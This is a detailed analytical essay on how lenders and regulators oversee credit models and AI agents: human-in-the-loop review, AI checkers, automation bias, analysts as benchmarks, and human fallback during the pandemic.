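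An analyst may not notice this problem either. If she reads the same file as the model and follows guidelines written before the recession, she will probably approve the same people. She has an advantage only if she knows something that isn't in the file, such as that a large local employer is about to close. During the pandemic, when relief programmes inflated credit scores, the index would have shown a change, but one that made applicants look safer. An analyst who knew about the programmes could have distrusted the higher scores.

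Declined applicants are harder to monitor by outcomes because the lender never sees whether they would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. If a model wrongly declines every freelancer, neither back-testing nor early missed payments will reveal it. A challenger model might score freelancers differently, but the lender couldn't tell from outcomes which model was right. Analysts who review a random sample of declined applications could notice the pattern. The critics can answer that approving a few declined applicants at random would provide better evidence, though it can be expensive.

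How much a firm needs the human comparison therefore depends largely on how soon it learns outcomes and which cases it learns them for. A card-fraud team has little need for it, a car lender can use it in a model's first months, and a life insurer may need it for many years. Once a firm has good outcome data on the relevant cases, it should give that data more weight than its analysts' opinions. If the analysts thought a group of approved borrowers was too risky, but the group repaid as the model predicted, the analysts were probably wrong.

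### Answering for the whole process

Human-in-the-loop has attracted a different criticism, which is that checking each output is a poor way to control a complicated process. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, called it inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process in which they use the technology, as firms did before they had it. (An earlier version of the article named IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, instead of the FSB.)

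Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, expressed a similar view at a central banking conference in Portugal on 29 June. She said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. In the speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she pointed out that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024. At the faster pace, agents could handle tasks eight times as long after a year, so a review process designed for today's agents could soon be out of date.

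Firms had raised the problem before the officials did. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, where several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and setting limits on the outcomes of whole AI systems. They also doubted that they could keep validating models in their usual way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar concern among members of the consortium, which succeeded an earlier public-private forum, that human-in-the-loop oversight might come under increasing strain as firms adopted agents. The difficulty these firms describe is real, although they also have an obvious interest in cheaper controls.

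Suppose an agent handles a loan application from start to finish. It reads the borrower's payslip, calculates her income, checks her credit, sets an interest rate and drafts an offer. When calculating her income, it mistakes a one-off bonus for regular pay. The employee who reviews the offer sees a tidy file with a high income and approves the loan, which would be reasonable if the income figure were right.

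Someone responsible for the whole process could look for this kind of error by comparing a sample of calculated incomes with the original payslips. They could also cap the loans an agent may offer, track complaints and missed payments, and make sure staff can stop the agent. These controls become more useful as the agent takes more steps. If an agent takes 200 steps per application and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, about 18% of applications will contain at least one error.

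The FSB's draft guidance of June 2026 describes six ways for people to oversee AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human*. For agents, it favours "human-in-command", in which people set the limits on what an agent may do but don't approve each decision. It still recommends human approval, or authorisation by two parties, for agents' payments above a set amount.

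One of the FSB's examples shows that people can approve the rules a system uses instead of its individual outputs. A large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. Its agent proposes new fraud-detection rules, and analysts approve each one before it takes effect, so a single human decision can govern many payments. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the system helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year. We can't tell from these figures how much the analysts' approval contributed.

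The FSB's presentation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the draft report's 12 practices as a reference for firms, not an international standard. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the final report, released in October, also has 12 practices.

Advocates of a human share can accept most of this. The officials criticised having a person check every output, whereas a lender with a 5% human share lets its model decide the other 95%. An executive responsible for a process also needs evidence of whether it works, and one source is a random sample of cases that analysts decide without seeing the model's answer. The firm still needs the responsible executive, because otherwise it could collect a monthly disagreement rate that no one has the authority to act on.

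The officials' view is harder to reconcile with the HKMA's advice on the early stage of generative AI. But a bank could follow that advice while the number of customers is small, and use what its staff learn to design controls for the whole process.

### AI systems that check AI systems

If an agent takes hundreds of steps, people may be unable to follow them all, even in a sample. The FSB's draft suggests that firms might need another AI agent to help monitor the steps. This second agent would alert people when performance fell below a threshold or an agent exceeded its limits, but the firm and its staff would remain accountable. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are already experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which IOSCO calls "AI as a judge" in a toolkit it completed in May 2026.

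An AI checker can examine every case and every step, and it doesn't get tired. The main objection is that it may share the weaknesses of the model it checks, especially if both come from the same supplier or were trained on similar data. The FSB has a related worry that institutions across the financial system could behave alike if many of them rely on the same few models.

Suppose a model decides 20,000 applications a month and gets 2% of them, or 400, wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the errors leaves 40. Now suppose half of the errors come from a new kind of payslip that both the model and the checker misread. The checker catches none of those 200 errors and 90% of the other 200, so it leaves 220.

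| | Independent checker | Checker with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 400 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 360 | 180 |
| Errors left | 40 | 220 |
| Errors expected in a random sample of 500 passed cases | 1 | 5–6 |

The firm sees only the errors the checker catches, and 180 alerts might look like an improvement, since a better model would also produce fewer alerts. The firm can plant known errors to test the checker, but this tests only for the kinds of errors someone has thought of.

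A human share is useful here because analysts can review cases that the checker passed. If they recognise every error, they will find at least four in a sample of 500 about 80% of the time when the checker has the shared weakness, but only about 2% of the time when it doesn't. Analysts can misread the new payslip too, but they are more likely to help if they work from the original documents rather than the agent's summary. A checker from another supplier would also help, to the extent that its mistakes are different. In either case, the firm needs to measure how much the errors overlap, because it can learn little from the number of layers of checking alone.

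### How American guidance changed

American regulators have moved away from detailed instructions on how to monitor models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and its appendix on safety, soundness and compliance.

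The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis and continuing monitoring but describes them much more briefly. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, lists early-warning measures, detailed benchmarking procedures and override analysis among the topics regulators dropped. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to track how overrides performed. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, counted as a sign that the model might need revision.

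Override analysis combines human judgment with outcome monitoring. Suppose analysts approve 200 applicants whom the model would have declined, and the model predicts that 15% of them, or 30, will default. If only 18 do, the analysts are probably using information that the model doesn't include. The lender can then identify it and perhaps add it to the model. The lender can't run the same test when analysts decline people whom the model would have approved. Banks can still do this analysis, but the regulators no longer describe it.

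The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can act, however, if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance comes closest to recommending a gradual start when a bank urgently needs a model it has not finished validating. In that case, the regulators suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

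The guidance covers conventional credit-scoring models, including those built with machine learning, but excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. If an American bank copied the FSB's fraud example, the guidance would therefore not cover its agent and might not cover the rules the agent wrote.

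The regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Meanwhile, the OCC and the Federal Reserve began to raise AI in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts, according to Tolomia (2026). Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still had to manage the risks themselves. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, published in *American Banker*, made a more specific criticism, asking whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. The British and international officials wanted something close to this kind of individual accountability.

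State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The same month, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that federal examiners also had tools they could use without new rules.

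On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with the generative systems and agents excluded in April. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider how serious a failure would be before they consider how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The more serious the consequences, the stronger the case for limiting an agent's freedom and having people oversee it directly.

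The OCC's framework distinguishes human-in-the-loop from "human-on-the-loop", in which people monitor a system and can step in but don't approve each action. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the choice can depend on the system's autonomy, the number of cases and how easily the bank can reverse a mistake. Banks may monitor average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, and may test fallback processes for their more consequential systems. The OCC thus allows human approval, outcome monitoring and control of the whole process, but doesn't require any of them.

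The OCC's framework isn't binding, but banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). In October, before the OCC issued the framework, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks, warning that these could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks (*Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, Law360). The framework doesn't resolve that complaint, because it gives examiners more questions to ask without giving banks any new duties.

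## Whether human decisions are a sound benchmark

Everyone in this debate agrees that a firm needs something to check its model against, but they disagree about whether its own staff's decisions are good enough to use. To be a sound benchmark, those decisions should be reasonably accurate, independent of the model, and consistent, so that an application gets much the same answer whoever reads it.

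### How consistent people are

The insurance staff described earlier typically differed by roughly half when they assessed identical cases. Bank managers who rate business loans look far more consistent. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, examined 37,449 ratings that a large American bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each borrower from 1 (very safe) to 15 (very risky). A manager then set the final rating, based on the scorecard's rating, the firm's accounts and softer information, such as how its owners had behaved in a downturn. Managers often disagreed with the scorecard, usually because they saw more risk. When it gave a 9, the most common rating, they left 7,671 ratings unchanged, raised 3,133 by one or two notches and lowered 1,304 by one or two.

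Harding and Vasconcelos trained several algorithms to predict the managers' final ratings. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. It matched the manager's rating in just under 96% of cases, whereas always guessing the most common rating would have matched about 24%. Even without the scorecard's rating, it matched nearly 95%. The managers' ratings could not be this predictable if they were made on a whim. But the bank rated the average customer more than eight times, so the algorithm may partly have learned to repeat a customer's earlier ratings, and the managers may have been repeating them too.

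Of the 328 managers, 14 were much harder to predict, at the 5% significance level, and they differed from the algorithm by about three notches on average. Harding and Vasconcelos conclude that a small number of managers account for most of the deviations. The count alone is weak evidence for this, because a 5% test on 328 managers would flag about 16 by chance. Three notches is a big gap on a 15-point scale, although averages for people selected as extreme tend to overstate the true difference. If one such manager joined a small review team, the disagreement rate could jump without any change in the model.

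The bank managers also started from the scorecard's number, while the insurance staff may have had no starting number. People who adjust the same number tend to agree more than people who start without one, so some of the managers' consistency probably comes from the scorecard. The algorithm's match with the managers rose from 91.2% in 2010 to 96.4% in 2018. Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the scorecard may have improved or that managers may have come to rely on it more, but they can't tell which. If managers were relying on it more, they were becoming more consistent but less independent.

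A 96% match doesn't show that the managers were right. If they had rated every restaurant two notches too risky, the algorithm would have learned to do the same and matched them just as well. Harding and Vasconcelos ignored defaults, partly because they had only 359 and partly because business lenders often renegotiate loans before borrowers default. They suggest that the bank could get very similar ratings faster and more cheaply without the managers. That is useful only if the managers' ratings were worth copying. The algorithm would also learn nothing new once the managers were gone.

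### How well people predict repayment

In the car-lending experiment, the model's loans defaulted less often than the underwriters' loans. Underwriters did even worse against an automated system in an older mortgage comparison. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) describes a test by Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders. The test covered nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought under an affordable-housing programme. Underwriters had assessed the loans by hand. The researchers later ran them through a reconstruction of Freddie Mac's 1995 automated system and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. In the table, a rate of 1 is the average for all the loans.

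| People's rating | Model's rating | Share of loans | Relative rate of 90-day delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

People and the model disagreed on 48% of the loans, and the model was right far more often. Across all the loans, those that people accepted had a delinquency rate 1.03 times the average, and those they marked "caution" had a rate 0.96 times the average. For the model, the figures were 0.21 and 1.63. In this sample, the people's ratings contained practically no information about who would fall behind.

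This test is somewhat unfair to the human underwriters. Lenders had made all of these loans, so the sample leaves out the applicants underwriters rejected, who may have been the worst risks. A loan marked "caution" may also have gone ahead because someone saw a good reason to make it. Freddie Mac was also promoting the system, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, the gap is very large, and the model's builders could hardly have known in 1995 how these borrowers would be doing in 2001.

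People can improve on a model's decisions when they have information it lacks. The 428 lenders in the slider experiment by Costello and colleagues were firms that sell to other businesses on credit. When firms could adjust the model's score, their customers' payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other firms' customers. But the extra discretion led to a detectable improvement in credit risk only for private companies that had neither public accounts nor social media profiles.

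These results seem to conflict with the car-lending experiment, where people did worst on complex loans. This may be because the sellers had dealt with their customers before and knew things about them that weren't in the model's data, whereas a car underwriter usually sees only the applicant's file. If so, a lender should trust its analysts most when they disagree with the model because of a specific fact it didn't have, such as a dealer's report that the applicant has changed jobs, and less when they only have a bad impression of the applicant.

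Costello and colleagues also found that the slider led firms to take worse credit risks when competing for a customer, but their sales orders grew more. The firms may have been accepting some risk to win business, while the model predicted only late payment. Human decisions are a misleading benchmark if people are pursuing a different goal from the one the model was built for. Before treating such a disagreement as an error on either side, a lender should check what its analysts are trying to achieve and how it pays them. The experiment covered only a few months, so it can't show the long-run effect on the firms' losses.

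### Bias in the benchmark and in the model

People can predict repayment fairly well overall and still treat one group worse than another. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied an Asian company that made loans of about $450. Employees regularly trained to apply consistent criteria decided every application without AI. For one month, the company instead approved everyone, which revealed who would repay. Hu and colleagues built a statistical model of the employees' choices from 33 months of ordinary decisions, then applied it to applicants from the month when everyone was approved.

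Among applicants who would repay, the simulated employees approved women 9.69 percentage points more often than men. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a low opinion of men's creditworthiness, which mattered less once a borrower had a record with the company. The rest came from a preference for women that repayment records didn't change.

The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the repayment records of loans that the simulated employees approved. The model never saw the employees' opinions, but their decisions determined which men and women appeared in its data. The model's gap was 7.49 points, smaller than the employees' gap. When the researchers removed both biases from the simulated employees and trained the model again, its gap was still 5.57 points. By this estimate, the employees' biases account for only about a quarter of the model's gap, so a lender can't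 assume that correcting its staff's decisions would close the gap in its model.

A biased benchmark can make a fair model look faulty. Suppose that, among applicants who would repay, analysts approve 70% of women and 60% of men, while a new model approves 70% of both. The comparison will show the model approving many men whom the analysts decline, and a manager who trusts the analysts might tighten the model's approval criteria.

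Gender can still affect the final decision when the model leaves it out. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked people to estimate strangers' maths scores from their age, gender and education, and showed them an average score for similar test-takers. When the average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates overall, although the women had scored higher. When men and women had separate averages, the difference in estimates was close to zero. These are preliminary laboratory results, and estimating maths scores is very different from underwriting. Still, the results suggest that a lender that leaves gender out of its model should also hide it from reviewers where possible, along with names that reveal it.

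### What happens when people see the model's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students at a Swiss university predicted strangers' maths results from short profiles. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the two sources gave almost identical estimates. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

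The students were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its estimates, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they tended to make smaller adjustments. A reviewer who behaved this way would be least useful when the model made its largest errors. However, the students had no expertise in the task and could not find out more about the people in the profiles. A credit analyst who can compare an income figure with a payslip has a better chance of spotting a large mistake.

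Members of the public who judged loan applications and bail cases online had similar trouble. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), found that a model's advice usually made participants' predictions more accurate. But participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the model's, and they didn't rely on the model less when it performed worse. They also showed racial bias in how they used its advice.

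Experienced professionals may resist a model's influence better. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. If the officers had followed the scores closely, applicants would have gained a lot from having the higher score shown.

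Showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect could easily be zero. Lee and colleagues could rule out an effect much larger than one point. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an effect of one point would mean about a quarter more admissions. The experiment therefore rules out heavy reliance on the scores but not a moderate influence.

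The result is most relevant to complicated business loans, where a banker reads a long file and the score is one of many inputs. The admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. A car-loan analyst has a thinner file and may see a recommendation to approve or decline, which is harder to ignore. In the Wisconsin bail experiment, judges who saw a specific recommendation agreed with it more often. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of a child-welfare hotline where staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Professionals with other information can evidently catch some errors, but lenders would need to test whether their own analysts do.

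Automation bias can hide a failing model. Suppose analysts working alone get 20% of applications wrong, the model gets 10% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The analysts and the model would disagree on 26% of applications. If the analysts see the model's answer and adopt it without judging the case themselves 30% of the time, the recorded disagreement rate is about 18%. Suppose the model's error rate then doubles to 20%, but the analysts trust it more and adopt its answer half the time. The recorded rate falls to 16%, which appears as an improvement in the lender's monthly report.

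### Habits and lost skills

Blind review prevents an analyst from copying the model's answer on the case in front of her, but it can't undo what she has learned or forgotten from working with the model on other cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines separate measures for these changes. The "immediate effect" is what happens when people get a model's help for the first time. The "habituation effect" is the difference between people who have had its help all along and people who are getting it for the first time. The sum of these two effects is the model's total effect at that point. The "skilling effect" compares people who have just lost the model's help with people who never had it.

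For example, after a year, analysts who have never used the model might get 80% of decisions right. Similar analysts using it for the first time get 85% right, and those who have used it all year get 82%. When the lender takes the model away from some of the regular users, those analysts get only 76% right.

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 85% − 80% | +5 points |
| Habituation | 82% − 85% | −3 points |
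| Total | 82% − 80% | +2 points |
| Skilling | 76% − 80% | −4 points |

This lender would see that its analysts do better with the model than without it, but might miss that they have become worse at working alone. Its blind reviews and its fallback would then be less accurate. The skilling effect can also be positive if people learn from the model's advice.

Nobody can yet say which is more common among credit analysts. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, over half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over time. They describe the evidence on lost skills as "nascent". Trust in a model doesn't always grow, either. Lee and colleagues report that judges in Virginia used a risk score less over time.

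Many trials would miss these changes because they randomise cases. An analyst who sees the model's score on every other application can apply what she learns from one file to the next, so her "unassisted" decisions aren't those of someone who has never used the model. The Wisconsin experiment had this design. Wang and Baiocchi note that a test for carry-over there found none but may have been too weak to detect it.

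### Making an imperfect benchmark useful

A lender could manage some of these problems by rotating its analysts, so that each spends, say, one quarter a year deciding applications without seeing the model's output. This should keep them in practice, although no one knows whether three months is long enough. A permanent team that never sees the model would be more independent, but with only four members, the benchmark could shift whenever one left. Rotation spreads the work over more people, so one unusually strict analyst has less effect on the benchmark.

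Instructions may help too. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports that loan officers in a field experiment by Tian Lu made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. Such encouragement makes people better at working with a model, but it is less clear whether it makes them a more independent check on it.

A lender can test its analysts by slipping cases with known outcomes into their ordinary work. For example, it might take 200 pairs of old loans, one repaid and one defaulted in each pair, and ask analysts which borrower was riskier. Someone guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%. The lender can give the model the same test if those loans weren't in its training data. Individual loans make poor test cases because a sound borrower can default after losing a job, and a reckless one can repay through luck.

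Planted factual errors are better for measuring automation bias, because each has a right answer. The lender could prepare 80 files in which the model has mistaken a one-off bonus for regular income, and show the model's recommendation in a random half of them. If analysts catch 32 of the 40 errors with the recommendation hidden but only 22 of 40 with it shown, the difference directly estimates how much seeing it reduces the share of errors they catch. The lender should tell staff that it runs such tests, without saying when, and remove the files before any decision takes effect.

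The most important defence of the human benchmark is that it can reveal a change even if it is often wrong. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy will still show whether someone is gaining weight. But the comparison is only partly right, because a benchmark's random errors also make it less sensitive. If people get a fraction *h* of decisions wrong, the model gets *m* wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

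disagreement rate = *h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*) = *h* + *m*(1 − 2*h*)

When the model's error rate rises by ten points, the disagreement rate rises by only ten points times (1 − 2*h*). The table shows the effect of a rise in the model's error rate from 10% to 20%. The last column is the number of cases the lender needs before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

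| People's error rate | Disagreement before | Disagreement after | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 18% | 26% | 420 |
| 20% | 26% | 32% | 890 |
| 30% | 34% | 38% | 2,250 |
| 40% | 42% | 44% | 9,600 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Impossible |

A lender whose analysts are wrong 20% of the time can still notice the problem within a few months if it double-checks 400 cases a month. If its analysts are wrong 40% of the time, the lender would need two years of cases on each side of the change. The benchmark therefore has to be reasonably accurate as well as stable. The calculation also assumes that people and the model make unrelated mistakes. If the model starts making the same mistakes as the analysts, the disagreement rate will fall.

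The Freddie Mac loans are an example of an insensitive benchmark. When Gates and colleagues rescored them with the system's 2000 version, it accepted 87% of the loans, compared with 45% for the 1995 version, but the rate at which it disagreed with people rose only from 48% to 50%. A lender that tracked only the disagreement rate would have missed this large change in its model. It would have seen the change by tracking the direction of the disagreements, because the share of loans that only the model accepted rose from 21% to 43%, while the share that only people accepted fell from 28% to 7%.

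Harding and Vasconcelos' work suggests another way to keep a benchmark stable. A lender could train an algorithm to imitate its analysts' blind decisions, then freeze it. The algorithm could assess every application at almost no cost, and its decisions would never be affected by fatigue or growing deference to the model being monitored. It would miss any news that isn't in the file, though, so it could supplement the analysts but would be a poor replacement for them.

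### The study that would settle the matter

Most of the evidence deals with one part of the question at a time. Comparing firms' results before and after they change how they use people and AI can't fill this gap by itself. For example, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender that relied on people alone from 2016 to 2020, on AI alone until mid-2023, and then on loan officers working with AI. Comparing its results across these periods would mix the effect of its staff with the effects of changes in the economy and in the AI.

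A decisive study would randomise analysts instead of applications, using the design that Wang and Baiocchi propose. It would run for four half-year periods and need eight groups of analysts. One group would always see the model's recommendations and another would never see them. Three groups would start seeing them, one at the beginning of each of the second, third and fourth periods, and the other three would stop seeing them, one at each of the same points. With 80 analysts, each group would have about ten. Few lenders could spare that many analysts, so several lenders might need to take part.

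In every period, all the analysts would decide the same sample of files without seeing the model's answer. This would show how often they disagree, and whether the decisions of those who had worked with the model had become less accurate or closer to the model's. The lenders would also approve a random sample of the applicants they would normally decline, so that the researchers could use repayment to judge the analysts' and the model's decisions on both sides of the approval cutoff.

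The study would still need to show whether comparing people with the model catches problems that cheaper methods miss. Researchers could plant faults, such as a misread income field or a bias against freelancers, in a copy of the model that has no effect on customers. They could then measure how quickly the analysts' disagreements with the model raised an alarm, compared with a challenger model and back-tests against missed payments, with every method set to the same rate of false alarms. If the analysts' disagreements reliably raised the alarm first, the case for using people as a benchmark would be strong despite their errors. If a challenger model did as well, a lender would have little reason to pay for the human comparison, though it might still want people as a fallback. A sudden change in borrowers' circumstances is the hardest fault to test, because researchers can't cause a recession.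 The study would have to run until one happened, or until a smaller shock hit one lender's market but not the others.

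## Whether people can take over when a model fails

The pandemic gave lenders an unplanned test of human fallback. In the spring of 2020, models trained on years of steady growth had to judge borrowers who were losing jobs, postponing payments and receiving relief money. Staff could read about these changes in the news, but they were a useful fallback only if they judged these borrowers better than the models did and if lenders had enough staff to make a difference.

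### Car loans on either side of a credit score

Khoei studied how well people judged borrowers, using loans from the American lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. At Nissan, the chance that the automated system underwrote a loan jumped by 16 percentage points at a FICO score of 720. At Volkswagen, it jumped by 20 points at a score of 660 and by 24 points at 700. A Nissan borrower who scores 721 is about as risky as one who scores 719 but is more likely to get an automated decision, so comparing the two is a little like an experiment. Borrowers' incomes and use of co-signers didn't jump at the thresholds, which supports the comparison.

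Khoei studied about 180,000 new-car loans to borrowers within 20 points of a threshold. The study measured how the difference in defaults across the thresholds changed once the pandemic began, and attributed the change to automation. Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans near the thresholds defaulted about equally often. In Jansen and colleagues' experiment, also in steady times, the model had done better than people. After the pandemic began, Khoei found that automated loans became more likely to default than manual ones, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

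A second comparison used all 4.45 million loans in Khoei's data. Default rates at fully automated lenders rose relative to those at mixed lenders by 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 percentage points over the same three periods. The relative increase was largest among borrowers with below-median credit scores. Fully automated lenders also raised their interest rates by about 0.4 percentage points relative to mixed lenders.

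Khoei argues that analysts distrusted the inflated credit scores, anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries and made smaller loans relative to the value of the car, while the automated systems made no such adjustments. The gap near the thresholds was smaller for later loans, perhaps because lenders had retrained their models by then. Khoei's explanation is plausible, but it remains an inference because the data cover loans and not analysts' reasons.

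### How much of the 14 points to believe

An increase of 14.3 points is very large in a sample where only 2.7% of loans defaulted within 36 months. It is so large partly because Khoei estimates the effect of automating a loan by dividing the change in defaults at a threshold by the change in the chance of automated underwriting. After the pandemic began, crossing the threshold raised that chance by only about 5.6 points. Dividing by 5.6% turns a change in defaults of about 0.8 points into 14.3, and multiplies any error in the 0.8 by the same factor. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 26 points. The 12-month estimate of 3.6 points is significant only at the 10% level.

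Khoei's summary figures suggest that the true effect is much smaller. They imply that about 4% of the loans made before the pandemic defaulted within 36 months, but only about 1% of those made afterwards, probably because relief programmes helped borrowers keep paying. About 41% of the later loans were automated, so if these had defaulted 14.3 percentage points more often than the manual loans, the default rate for all the later loans would have been almost 6%.

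The estimate applies only to borrowers who got an automated decision because they scored just above a threshold, or about six in every 100. But even among so few borrowers, a 14.3-point increase in their default rate would add 0.8 points to the overall rate above the threshold, which would be most of the defaults there.

The general fall in defaults could have produced the result by itself. Before the pandemic, 4.8% of borrowers below the thresholds defaulted within 36 months, compared with 3.5% of those above. If both rates had dropped by three-quarters, to 1.2% and 0.9%, the gap would have shrunk from 1.3 percentage points to 0.3, even if nobody had changed how they underwrote loans. Khoei's equation adjusts for credit scores, but it uses the same adjustment before and after the pandemic began, so it may not remove this effect.

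The same method also gives implausible estimates for loan terms. It implies that, relative to manual loans, automated loans grew by about 69% and their loan-to-value ratio rose by 57 percentage points. That rise in the ratio would turn a $27,000 loan on a $30,000 car into one of about $44,000.

The comparison between lenders is more believable, but it has a similar weakness. Before the pandemic, 8.3% of the mixed lenders' loans defaulted within 36 months, compared with 2.2% at the fully automated lenders. The mixed lenders therefore had much more room to improve when defaults fell everywhere. Khoei compared borrowers with similar scores and incomes in the same period, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The result also means only that the automated lenders' advantage shrank, not that they ended up with more defaults than the mixed lenders.

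The study is a working paper, and its results changed considerably between drafts. Khoei's July 2025 draft used 13,924 loans near the same thresholds, made between January 2019 and September 2020. Automated loans did an estimated 4.5 points better than manual ones before the pandemic and 1.8 points worse after it began, a shift of 6.3 points. That draft found no meaningful change in loan size or loan-to-value ratio. A simpler comparison of 312,410 loans, without the thresholds, found a shift of only 0.4 to 0.5 points, and automated loans still defaulted slightly less often than manual ones afterwards. This comparison could be misleading because lenders choose which applications to automate. Together, the evidence suggests that people may have adapted somewhat better than models, but nobody has measured the difference well.

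### Why lenders could not just add people

If underwriters were better at judging borrowers during the pandemic, lenders had reason to send them more applications. But Khoei reports that the automated share of loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points, and attributes this to staffing. Underwriters were already busy, experienced ones were scarce, and new ones took a long time to develop judgment. Even experienced hires from other lenders had to learn their new employer's policies and get to know its dealers, and fully automated lenders had no manual operation to expand.

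Even the small shift towards people is doubtful. The 2.6 points come from comparing fully automated lenders with mixed ones. The fully automated lenders had hardly any manual underwriting to change, so the figure could instead mean that the mixed lenders automated more. Khoei's summary figures fit this reading, since the automated share near the thresholds rose from about 28% before the pandemic to 41% afterwards. Either way, lenders did not move a large part of their work to people.

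Mortgage lending provides better evidence on staffing. *How Resilient Is Mortgage Credit Supply?* (Fuster, Hizmo and colleagues, 2021) uses the refinancing boom set off by low interest rates in 2020 to study how quickly lenders could expand. Each loan officer handled 5.3 loans a month in the first quarter of 2020, 7.5 in the second and more than 8 from then until spring 2021. Existing staff thus increased their output by about half.

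Hiring was much slower. Lenders advertised more than two and a half times as many loan officer jobs in the third quarter as a year earlier, but test centres and half of the fingerprinting sites needed for licences had closed early in the pandemic. New licences fell by about half that spring. By October the industry had 11,200 fewer licences than past booms would have predicted, a shortfall equal to about a quarter of the number it normally gains between March and October. Lenders also found it hard to train beginners remotely, so many tried to hire experienced people from competitors, which doesn't increase the industry's total capacity. At the peak, a mortgage took 11 to 13 days longer to process than before the pandemic, when the average was about 48 days.

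These lenders were short of staff because business was booming, not because a model had failed. But any lender that plans to hire fallback staff only when it needs them could face the same shortage. A shock that breaks one lender's model will probably break its competitors' models too, and they will all be looking for the same underwriters. Technology didn't remove the bottleneck either. Fuster and colleagues found little evidence that online mortgage lenders expanded more easily than other non-bank lenders.

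### Online lenders that stopped lending

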